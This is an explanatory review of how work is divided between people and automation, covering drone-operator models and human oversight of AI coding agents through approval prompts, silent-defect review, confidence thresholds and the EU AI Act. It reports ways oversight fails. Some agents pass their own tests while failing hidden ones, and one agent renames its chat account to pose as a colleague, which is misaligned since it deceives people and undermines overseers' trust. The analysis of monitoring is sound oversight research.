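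The designer proposes a level of automation for every stage and tests the proposal against two sets of criteria. The primary criteria concern the operator. *Designing automation for human use*, a paper on the same model, covers four areas of human performance: mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing and is about to do), complacency and loss of skill. If the proposal would worsen any of these, the designer changes the level and tests again. The secondary criteria include how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. The result is a profile for each subtask, such as high automation for pointing the camera and low automation for ordering repairs.

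The procedure's weakness is that its criteria often conflict, and the model has no rule for weighing one against another. Software that marks cracked insulators reduces the operator's workload, but it may also make the operator less likely to look at the unmarked ones. Two designers could therefore follow every step and still reach different profiles if one cares more about workload.

The FAA's design standard is stricter. It allows automation only if it improves the system's performance without reducing people's involvement, situation awareness or performance of the task. Taken literally, that would rule out much useful automation, since involvement nearly always falls when a machine takes over part of a job.

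### What more automation gains and loses

The best-known attempt to measure these trade-offs is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues. They combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it worked at a higher level within a stage, or took over later stages as well. For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by how well people did, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed).

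| Measure | Average agreement with the degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 |

People with more automation therefore did better while it worked and worse when they had to take over. The researchers found no level below which designers could add automation without worsening performance when people took over, although medium automation is sometimes recommended as a way to avoid this tradeoff.

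They did find that the drawbacks seemed to increase sharply when software went from analysing a situation to choosing what to do about it. In the six experiments that crossed this line, the figure for manual performance after a breakdown was −0.90. That figure is far less reliable than it looks. Going by the results for the individual experiments, only two of the six seem to have measured it, and both came from the same Berlin laboratory.

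Manzey and colleagues' first life-support experiment compared three aids. The simplest diagnosed the fault, another also listed the necessary actions, and the most automated carried out the repair once the student had confirmed its plan. Only students with the most automated aid had trouble when they went back to working by hand, but students were just as likely to accept a wrong diagnosis whichever aid they had. Removing the list of actions may protect operators' skills, but they can still accept a wrong diagnosis from a simple diagnostic aid.

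Manzey and colleagues also describe a study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which the type of aid did affect how people handled its mistakes. Pilots in a simulator had to deal with ice on the wings or the tail. One aid only identified where the ice was, while another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than they would have with no aid, especially if the aid had recommended what to do.

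These experiments support a cautious rule that the drone's software should mark possible damage and the operator should decide about repairs. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that designers can go much further. They consider the selection of studies in the meta-analysis reasonable, but think that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so designers can't reliably predict what operators will do in one from experiments on the other. They would rather study complex work settings directly and derive design principles from what happens there. The disagreement matters to an employer because most of the 18 experiments used students, who have little skill to lose after an afternoon of practice.

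Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested twelve pilots in a simulator on a job much like the drone operator's. They had to follow a path, respond to warning lights and gauges, and find and attack targets on the ground. They always did the first two tasks by hand. In some trials they also did the targeting by hand, in others the computer found and identified each target but the pilot released the weapon, and in others the computer did all the targeting.

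Pilots followed the path most accurately when the computer did all the targeting, and least accurately when it did none. But they took longer to respond to the gauges when the computer released the weapons, averaging 3.81 seconds, compared with 3.28 seconds when they released the weapons themselves. So fully automating one subtask improved performance on one of the remaining subtasks and seemed to hurt it on the other.

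Hancock sees this as a reason to leave weapon release to the pilot, but the instructions suggest another explanation. Before the fully automated trial, but not the others, the experimenters told pilots that they would have to say afterwards how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly. The pilots watched the targeting closely enough that they almost always caught the planned mistake on the last target, but they were half a second slower on the gauges. This pattern is consistent with directed accountability and displacement, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the question from that of the automation. With 12 pilots and trials of four to six minutes, the experiment doesn't strongly support either explanation.

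### Counting the monitoring that a design creates

None of these methods estimates the total monitoring that the finished system will require. *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, by Amy Pritchett, So Young Kim and Karen Feigh, addresses this with measures for eight problems in how a design divides work, including workload, automation that interrupts people and automation pushed beyond the conditions it can handle. The most relevant measure here concerns mismatches, where a machine has the authority to carry out a subtask but a person remains responsible for it. The person then has to monitor the machine, so every mismatch adds work that doesn't appear in a simple list of who does what.

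Johnson's final report to NASA, *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation*, explains how to calculate the measures used in the research. The designer first breaks the work down into small actions and records who carries out each one, who is responsible for the result, how long it takes, when it next falls due and what information it uses. The designer then counts the actions that one agent carries out but another is responsible for, which gives a score before running a simulation. A computer then simulates the whole job, adding the monitoring that these mismatches create. If the simulated person has too much to do at once, less important actions have to wait.

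The researchers tried this on an airliner descending into Los Angeles, with four ways to divide the work and 90 simulated flights for each.

| How the work was divided | Subtasks with a mismatch | Interruptions to the pilot's checklists and briefings, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 3 | 0.18 |
| Mostly automated | 2 | 0.22 |
| Mixed | 1 | 0.99 |
| Mostly manual | 0 | 1.03 |

In the most automated version, the computer received instructions directly from air traffic control and managed the route and descent, while the pilot remained responsible for all three tasks. The pilot therefore had to confirm each message, target height and target speed. But the automated versions also interrupted the pilot much less often, an advantage that a designer would miss by looking only at mismatches between who performs a task and who is responsible for it.

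The simulated pilot dropped the extra monitoring when too many tasks arrived together. The researchers had programmed the pilot to put off less important work, so this is a prediction about real pilots, not evidence about them. The prediction is still worrying, because automation is most likely to encounter unusual situations during busy periods.

The scores also depend on a debatable assumption. Johnson treats the autopilot as responsible for heading, airspeed and vertical speed because it is certified to control them. Under FAA guidance, however, the pilot flying remains responsible for the flight path. If that responsibility includes those three subtasks, every score in the table goes up by three, and even the mostly manual version has three mismatches.

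In *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015) simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport under one air traffic controller. They combined five ways of dividing authority between the crews and the controller with five ways of dividing responsibility, which produced 25 versions of the same arrival. Each person's total work, including monitoring, depended more on their responsibilities than on their authority. Moving a task to someone else may therefore save its former owner very little work if that person is still responsible for it.

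Crews and controllers had to exchange the most information when they split the work about evenly, because each kept needing something the other had just changed.

The simulated people in this study never made mistakes and always monitored whatever they were responsible for. This is a sensible way to find out how much monitoring a design requires, but employers can't use the results to predict whether real people will do that monitoring, because the study assumes they will.

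Suppose proper monitoring of the power-line drone takes 5 minutes an hour for flight control, 5 for navigation and 20 for reconnaissance. If software does all three subtasks and the operator stays responsible for them, the design has three mismatches and creates 30 minutes of monitoring an hour. An operator with one drone can manage that. With two drones, monitoring fills the whole hour and leaves no time to talk to the power company.

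### Who can do it, who can help and what they need to see

Counting mismatches shows how much monitoring a design requires, but not whether the operator has what they need to do it. Interdependence analysis addresses this more directly. The roboticist Matthew Johnson and colleagues (no connection with the NASA report) described it in 2014. They designed it for people and robots that work together, starting from the view that giving a subtask to one seldom makes the other irrelevant.

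The designer lists the subtasks and asks who could perform each one. A person or machine may do all of a subtask reliably, all of it but unreliably, only part of it, or none of it. The designer then asks who could help, and whether that help is essential or would just make the work faster or more reliable. For every useful combination of performer and helper, the designer works out what each must be able to observe and predict about the other, and how each can direct or correct the other. These answers become requirements for the display and controls.

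| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can help | What they must be able to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control | The autopilot, reliably; the operator, too slowly in gusts | The operator, if the drone stays stable for long enough | The drone's attitude and height, and how long remains to recover |
| Navigation | The autopilot, unless its position is wrong | The operator, by comparing the video with the map | The route, the estimated position and how uncertain it is |
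| Reconnaissance | The software, with some misses; the operator, slowly | Each can check the other | The original pictures, the software's marks and any pylons it skipped |

If the display contains only pictures that the software has marked as showing possible damage, the operator can reject false alarms but can't find damage that the software missed. Even checking every mark won't prevent these omission errors. An employer who held the operator accountable for them would be asking for something the display makes impossible.

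The analysis also has weaknesses. Its entries are the designer's judgements, so a designer who overestimates what operators can do will produce a table that looks certain but is wrong. It also treats the subtasks one at a time, so it doesn't show which to drop if an operator could help with any of them but doesn't have time for them all. *Function Allocation* (2025), an early report on a systematic review from Idaho National Laboratory, suggests that researchers are still looking for methods that do more than describe what people and machines will do.

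### Which subtasks people hand over

Operators can often decide when to use automation. In 1994 John Lee and Neville Moray reported that people running a simulated pasteurisation plant tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than their own manual control. That is reasonable, but an operator's confidence may have little to do with how much harm a fault would do. A drone operator who is proud of spotting cracks might keep doing the reconnaissance and leave the autopilot to navigate unwatched, even if a navigation fault would do more harm.

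Letting people choose when to use automation can improve their work. *Attentional Considerations in Advanced Air Mobility Operations*, by Sato, Politowicz and colleagues, describes two experiments from 1995 in which people tracked a target, managed resources and monitored displays. When automation took over the tracking, participants found the work less demanding and did the remaining tasks more accurately, though more slowly. In the second experiment, participants who could switch the automation on and off did better across all the tasks than those whose automation followed a fixed schedule.

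Surveys are another way to find out what people would like to keep. In 2025 Yijia Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 American workers and a group of AI experts about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Both groups rated how much human involvement a task should have on a five-point scale, from AI doing it alone to a person being essential throughout. Workers often wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. In nearly half the occupations, workers most often preferred the middle of the scale, an equal partnership with AI.

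Such answers don't establish which tasks need a person. A worker may want to keep a task because they enjoy it or because losing it would threaten their job. The experts rated what AI can do, but a system that can do a task may still occasionally fail at it when nobody is watching. The survey method may be most useful to employers for identifying tasks that workers are unlikely to check once they're automated. If drone operators say they would happily give up navigation, for example, they probably won't check it very often unless someone gives them a reason to.

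### Ranking the drone's subtasks

To choose where the operator's next minute should go, a designer can estimate the loss that a minute of monitoring prevents. Let F be the number of faults an hour that the automation doesn't deal with, L the loss from each one, m the minutes an hour that monitoring takes, and q the chance that the operator notices and corrects a fault in time. The loss averted per minute of attention is

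F × L × q / m.

Suppose for now that the operator always catches the fault, so q is 1. The other numbers are made up, but a company could estimate its own from test flights, repair bills and interviews.

| Subtask | Faults per 100 hours | Loss per fault | Minutes of monitoring an hour | Loss averted per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control | 1 | $50,000 | 5 | $100 |
| Navigation | 4 | $10,000 | 5 | $80 |
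| Reconnaissance | 30 | $2,000 | 20 | $30 |

Flight control ranks first because a crash destroys the drone. Reconnaissance ranks last because checking pictures takes so long, even though its faults cause the largest total loss. On these figures, an employer who could hold the operator accountable for only one subtask would choose flight control.

The ranking changes once q depends on time. Let W be the time between the fault and the loss, R the time the operator needs to correct it, and T the time between checks. The operator has to notice the fault within W − R. If checks come at regular intervals and faults at random moments, then

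q = (W − R) / T,

up to a maximum of 1. (If R is longer than W, q is zero.) Suppose a gust that confuses the autopilot brings the drone down in four seconds, and the operator needs three seconds to recover. With two-second glances, 5 minutes an hour is enough to check the flight instruments every 24 seconds. The operator has one second in which to notice the problem, so the chance of catching it is 1 in 24. The other subtasks allow much more time.

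| Subtask | Time before the loss | Time to correct | Time between checks | Chance of catching it | Loss averted per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control | 4 seconds | 3 seconds | 24 seconds | 4 percent | $4 |
| Navigation | 120 seconds | 24 seconds | 120 seconds | 80 percent | $64 |
| Reconnaissance | 50 seconds | 8 seconds | 60 seconds | 70 percent | $21 |

Flight control falls from first place to last. Even if its faults were ten times as common, a minute spent on navigation would still prevent more loss than a minute spent on flight control. This margin is useful because rare faults are hard to count. A drone that averages one flight-control fault per 100 hours has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 hours of testing without any.

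The company would do better to move all 5 minutes from flight control to navigation and reconnaissance. Another minute and a quarter on navigation would let the operator check it every 96 seconds and catch every fault, and the rest could go to reconnaissance. This would raise the loss averted from about $761 to $899 an hour without increasing the operator's total effort.

Holding the operator accountable for crashes would instead draw attention to faults that the operator can almost never stop. It would also create the double bind that Woods described. The engineers should answer for flight control, since they can lengthen the four seconds the operator has to respond. If they programmed the drone to hover or descend slowly after a fault, so that the operator had 30 seconds, a check every 24 seconds would catch every fault in time. Flight control would then return to the top of the ranking,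 and it would make sense to hold the operator accountable for watching it.

The calculation assumes that operators recognise a fault whenever they look at it, but Manzey and colleagues' students often failed to do so when the aid was wrong. If the operator overlooks half the cracks that the software has missed, the figure for reconnaissance falls to about $10 a minute. Operators also make unnecessary corrections, whose cost should be subtracted from the total. The figures will also change during a flight, for the same reason that airlines ask crews to monitor more closely near the ground.

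The number of drones matters even more. Sato, Politowicz and colleagues estimate that one person might manage about 10 to 15 highly automated aircraft, though they base this on tasks that only resemble the real work. With ten of the power-line drones, an operator who did nothing else would have 6 minutes an hour for each. Navigation alone could take slightly more than that, so the company would have to find someone else to check the pictures or accept the software's mistakes. If the operator stayed responsible for all three subtasks on every drone, each hour would require 300 minutes of monitoring.

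## Human review of AI agents

The operator of an AI agent may have even less time than someone supervising ten drones, perhaps only seconds for each decision. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that does a task in many steps, using tools to search files, edit them and run commands. It can finish dozens of steps while its operator is still reading about the first. Most of the evidence on how operators cope with this speed comes from programming, where researchers can test whether the agent's work is correct.

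### Approval prompts

The usual safeguard is a checkpoint, which *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines as a point where the program pauses for a person's permission, clarification or other input. When a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code proposes a command, the software compares it with rules the user has set. If no rule covers the command, the software displays it, and the user can approve it, reject it, or tell the software not to ask about such commands again.

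Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic ran a better test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click all along.

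*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. The checking rule makes this unsurprising. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a proper reading takes 20 seconds. Reading every prompt then takes about five and a half hours for each dangerous command found. That is worth the time if the command would have leaked a company's source code, but an operator who has just approved 200 harmless commands has little reason to expect the next one to be dangerous.

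By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that approves some commands without a prompt. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which can do nearly anything a dangerous command can.

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for most individual and small-team users. In an experiment, the check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, but the gap between the check and the testers is very large. Adding human approval to the check would have helped little, since testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that it let through.

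The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not by what criteria, so the experiment can't show how they would have performed if they had expected to be held accountable for dangerous approvals in particular.

Records of ordinary use suggest that experienced users supervise agents differently, not just less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports data that Anthropic released in early 2026. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, at about 9 percent of steps compared with 5 percent for new users.

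These habits are consistent, because someone who approves each action can stop the agent by rejecting one, while someone who lets it run has to interrupt. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users step in when something seems unusual, much as Senders's observers looked at pointers near the limit. The data don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the others at the start. The agent also paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, so a good part of this supervision depends on the agent detecting its own uncertainty.

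### Confident reviewers and silent defects

Some of the worst mistakes involve no dangerous command. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a set of automated tests in two, and passed the tests but contained a silent defect in the other two. The researchers warned all participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

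In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error immediately, because the balance should be zero. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its work might not reveal it.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 attempts with usable results. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

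| How the attempt ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| Made further checks, but only generic ones | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 37 of the 43 failures, the participant made at least one extra check, which would have satisfied a manager who required one. Most participants put in some effort, but they often directed it at the wrong things. This is a good reason to specify what the operator must check, provided that somebody knows what to specify. Asking participants to show that refunds reduce the balance would have exposed the defect, whereas telling them to review the code would have changed little.

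Handing the checks to the agent can still leave faults undetected. *FeatureArc* (2026), which evaluated coding agents without human reviewers, found 239 stages of work in which an agent's own tests covered every stated criterion and passed, but the code failed hidden tests.

Halfway through the session, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first half and 51 percent in the second. They were no more likely to make an extra check, but they chose better where to check. Their average confidence barely changed. One participant said that failing a task they had felt good about made them suspect a trap. Practice may account for some of the improvement, since everyone saw their results, leaving no comparison group.

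Seeing the agent fail may also have made people briefly more attentive. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the evidence is weak. In Manzey's life-support experiments, by contrast, an early failure seemed to keep people checking for the rest of the session.

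More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A beginner held accountable by their employer for an agent's code may try harder but still not know what to test.

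Activity was a poor guide to how well participants reviewed. They spent about 11 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 6 minutes on those where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, but an employer who counted keystrokes could easily mistake careful reading for idleness. Eye tracking did not reliably distinguish success from failure either.

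### Choosing what to review

Reviewing every action spreads operators' attention too thinly, so someone has to decide which actions they will review. The system could prompt them only about actions that are hard to undo or that affect something outside the agent's own workspace. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 commands are of this kind and the one dangerous command is among them. The time needed to find it falls from five and a half hours to about 17 minutes. The operator also has a better reason to read each prompt, since one in 50 is now dangerous.

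*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which this would have helped. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. Instead of looking Turner up, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. An operator who had to approve just those two would have had a fair chance of noticing the problem. But the same policy would not have stopped the faulty refund code, because that code was easy to undo and did no harm until somebody used it.

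Operators can also review the agent's plan before it starts work. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of requests to run a command. People evidently engage with plans more, though they may often reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they found a mistake.

A study by Wang and colleagues gives some support to early review. In 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, the typical error occurred 18 percent of the way through. However, only 37 of the errors arose while the agents were defining the task or choosing what to do. Most of the others arose while they were carrying out a step or interpreting its result, so a plan review would not have caught them. In 72 percent of the failed runs, evidence against the error appeared before the end, and the agents usually ignored it. An operator might therefore do more good by checking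 contradictions as they arise. An AI model classified the errors. The sample contained no successful runs, so the study can't show how many sound plans an operator would have to read to find a bad one.

Another approach is to review the cases where the agent is least certain. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, worked out how much review this would take for 16 AI systems that audited 750 patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and said how confident it was. Under the proposed policy, the hospital would accept verdicts above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a clinician. If s is the share of verdicts accepted, a the accuracy of those verdicts and h the share of reviewed cases that end up right, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

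R = s × a + (1 − s) × h.

Chatrath and colleagues set the thresholds on half the cases and tested them on the other half. They required 95 percent confidence that reliability was at least 76 percent, and assumed that h was 90 percent. Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed very different amounts of review:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5 percent | 72.8 percent |
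| Cases sent to a clinician | 29.6 percent | 39.2 percent |
| Lowest h that still meets the target | 67.7 percent | 80.5 percent |

GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its confidence predicted its mistakes less well. In random pairs of one right and one wrong verdict, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 about 60 percent (counting ties as half). Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five levels of confidence, and could meet the target only by sending every case to a clinician.

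These review loads are calculated, since no clinicians took part. The 90 percent assumption is also demanding. Judging by the systems' accuracy without review, clinicians would have to correct roughly 40 percent of Sonnet 5's mistakes in the cases they saw, or 45 percent of GPT-5.4's, and leave every correct verdict unchanged to meet the target. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 39 percent of the silent defects. Clinicians may well do better on familiar work, but a hospital should measure this before relying on it.

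*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) starts from a fixed review budget and calculates which uncertain cases are most worth sending to a person. It assumes the reviewer makes no mistakes, so its results are best read as an upper limit.

The confidence score can be arbitrary. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers by topic, using eight reasonable set-ups. Accuracy stayed between 68 and 70 percent, but the same review threshold flagged from 0.9 to 41 percent of answers, depending on the set-up. An organisation could therefore greatly reduce its review load by changing the set-up, without making the answers more accurate. Having a person review only the questions on which the set-ups disagreed would not be safe either, because all eight agreed on a label that differed from the human coders'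 label for 191 questions.

Reviewing only uncertain cases also leaves high-confidence mistakes unread. In the hospital example, the policy would accept 264 of Sonnet 5's 375 test verdicts without review, and about 43 of those would be wrong. It makes sense to hold the person who chose the threshold accountable for these errors, rather than the clinician.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

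The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants would count as high-risk, but an ordinary coding agent normally would not.

Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop these systems or market them under their own name. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Separate verification matters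 because people often do less when they share a check.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

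The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The requirement for authority and support addresses the double bind that Woods described. But the Act settles only part of an accountability arrangement, because it requires deployers to say who will oversee a system but not which outputs that person should check or how many cases one person can handle. A regulator could argue that someone with two seconds per case lacks the necessary support, but the articles set no numerical threshold. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance rules in general list what overseers must be able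 to do but rarely address whether they realistically can.

Yorke also compared 37 UK and EU policy documents and found that the EU documents assign much of the testing to providers but let them choose important measures and acceptance thresholds. A provider's choice of threshold could therefore determine what an overseer sees.

The legal duties in these two articles also fall on organisations, not on the individual overseer. The employer decides whether the overseer has to explain a missed error, and to whom. Naming someone under Article 26 may therefore do little to direct that person's attention unless the employer also gives them a specific task, the time to do it and a reason to expect questions.

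### Who should own a judgement?

Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that institutions should specify which judgements a person must own. The owner must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, answer challenges and take responsibility for corrections. Ye's main example is a researcher who uses AI to review a colleague's paper. The researcher could let the AI polish the wording, but would have to own the judgement about whether the paper's findings are new. Proof that AI wrote a criticism doesn't show whether the researcher understands and can defend it.

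Ye offers two illustrative cases and no experiment. The coding study provides some indirect evidence, though it didn't make participants responsible for a particular judgement. Participants fixed 26 of the 40 silent defects for which they tested a task-specific risk, and 2 of the 31 for which they did not. But they chose their own checks, so the more skilled programmers may have been better at both choosing tests and fixing code.

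An economic model by Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives another reason to think that ownership could help. Let q be the share of an AI system's drafts that contain a defect, k the average time it takes to find one, r the time to repair it and d the time it costs somebody later if the reviewer misses it. The best time to spend checking a draft is

V = k × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = k / (d − r).

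Checking isn't worthwhile if q, the chance that a draft is defective, is no greater than the threshold q₀. Suppose one draft in ten is defective, a defect takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and missing one causes a loss, d, of 600 minutes. The reviewer should then check for about 12 minutes. But if the reviewer expects to bear only a tenth of that loss, d falls to 60 minutes and the reviewer does best not to check at all. Making the reviewer answer for missed defects could restore the reason to check.

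Making a reviewer bear the full cost would not correct a mistaken belief about the system. A reviewer who thinks that one draft in a hundred is defective will still check for less than a minute. Lijo tested this kind of over-trust on AI reviewers, not people. When the instructions gave a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when they gave the true rate, and it passed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of briefs rather than none.

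Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of agents undermines people's ability to take ownership of anything. The user has to pursue a goal while granting permissions, judging the agent's accuracy and anticipating harm. The agent produces more material than the user can follow, and the user's own skills fade, as Bainbridge described. They also warn of a feedback loop in which further training of the agents reinforces poor oversight. Their remedies include deliberate pauses at important points, displays that help people catch up with what the agent has done, job rotation and practice to preserve skills.

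This position paper draws on earlier research and does not test the remedies. The dangerous-command experiment provides good support for its claim about attention. The claim that using agents erodes the skills needed to oversee them is harder to assess, because each experiment described here lasted a single session.

Jovchevski and colleagues think that an operator who fails to consult readily available evidence may be negligent, but that errors caused by an unreasonable workload are not automation bias. By that standard, a programmer with plenty of time who never tests refunds may deserve some blame. An operator who has to approve hundreds of commands a day deserves much less, and naming that person as the overseer would come close to creating what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

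Ownership therefore looks most promising for a few judgements that the operator has the time, evidence and skill to make. In the refund task, an employer could ask the programmer to show before release that a refund reduces the balance. The programmer would then own that check, while the approval system's designers would be accountable for the number of prompts and for the commands it never showed anyone.
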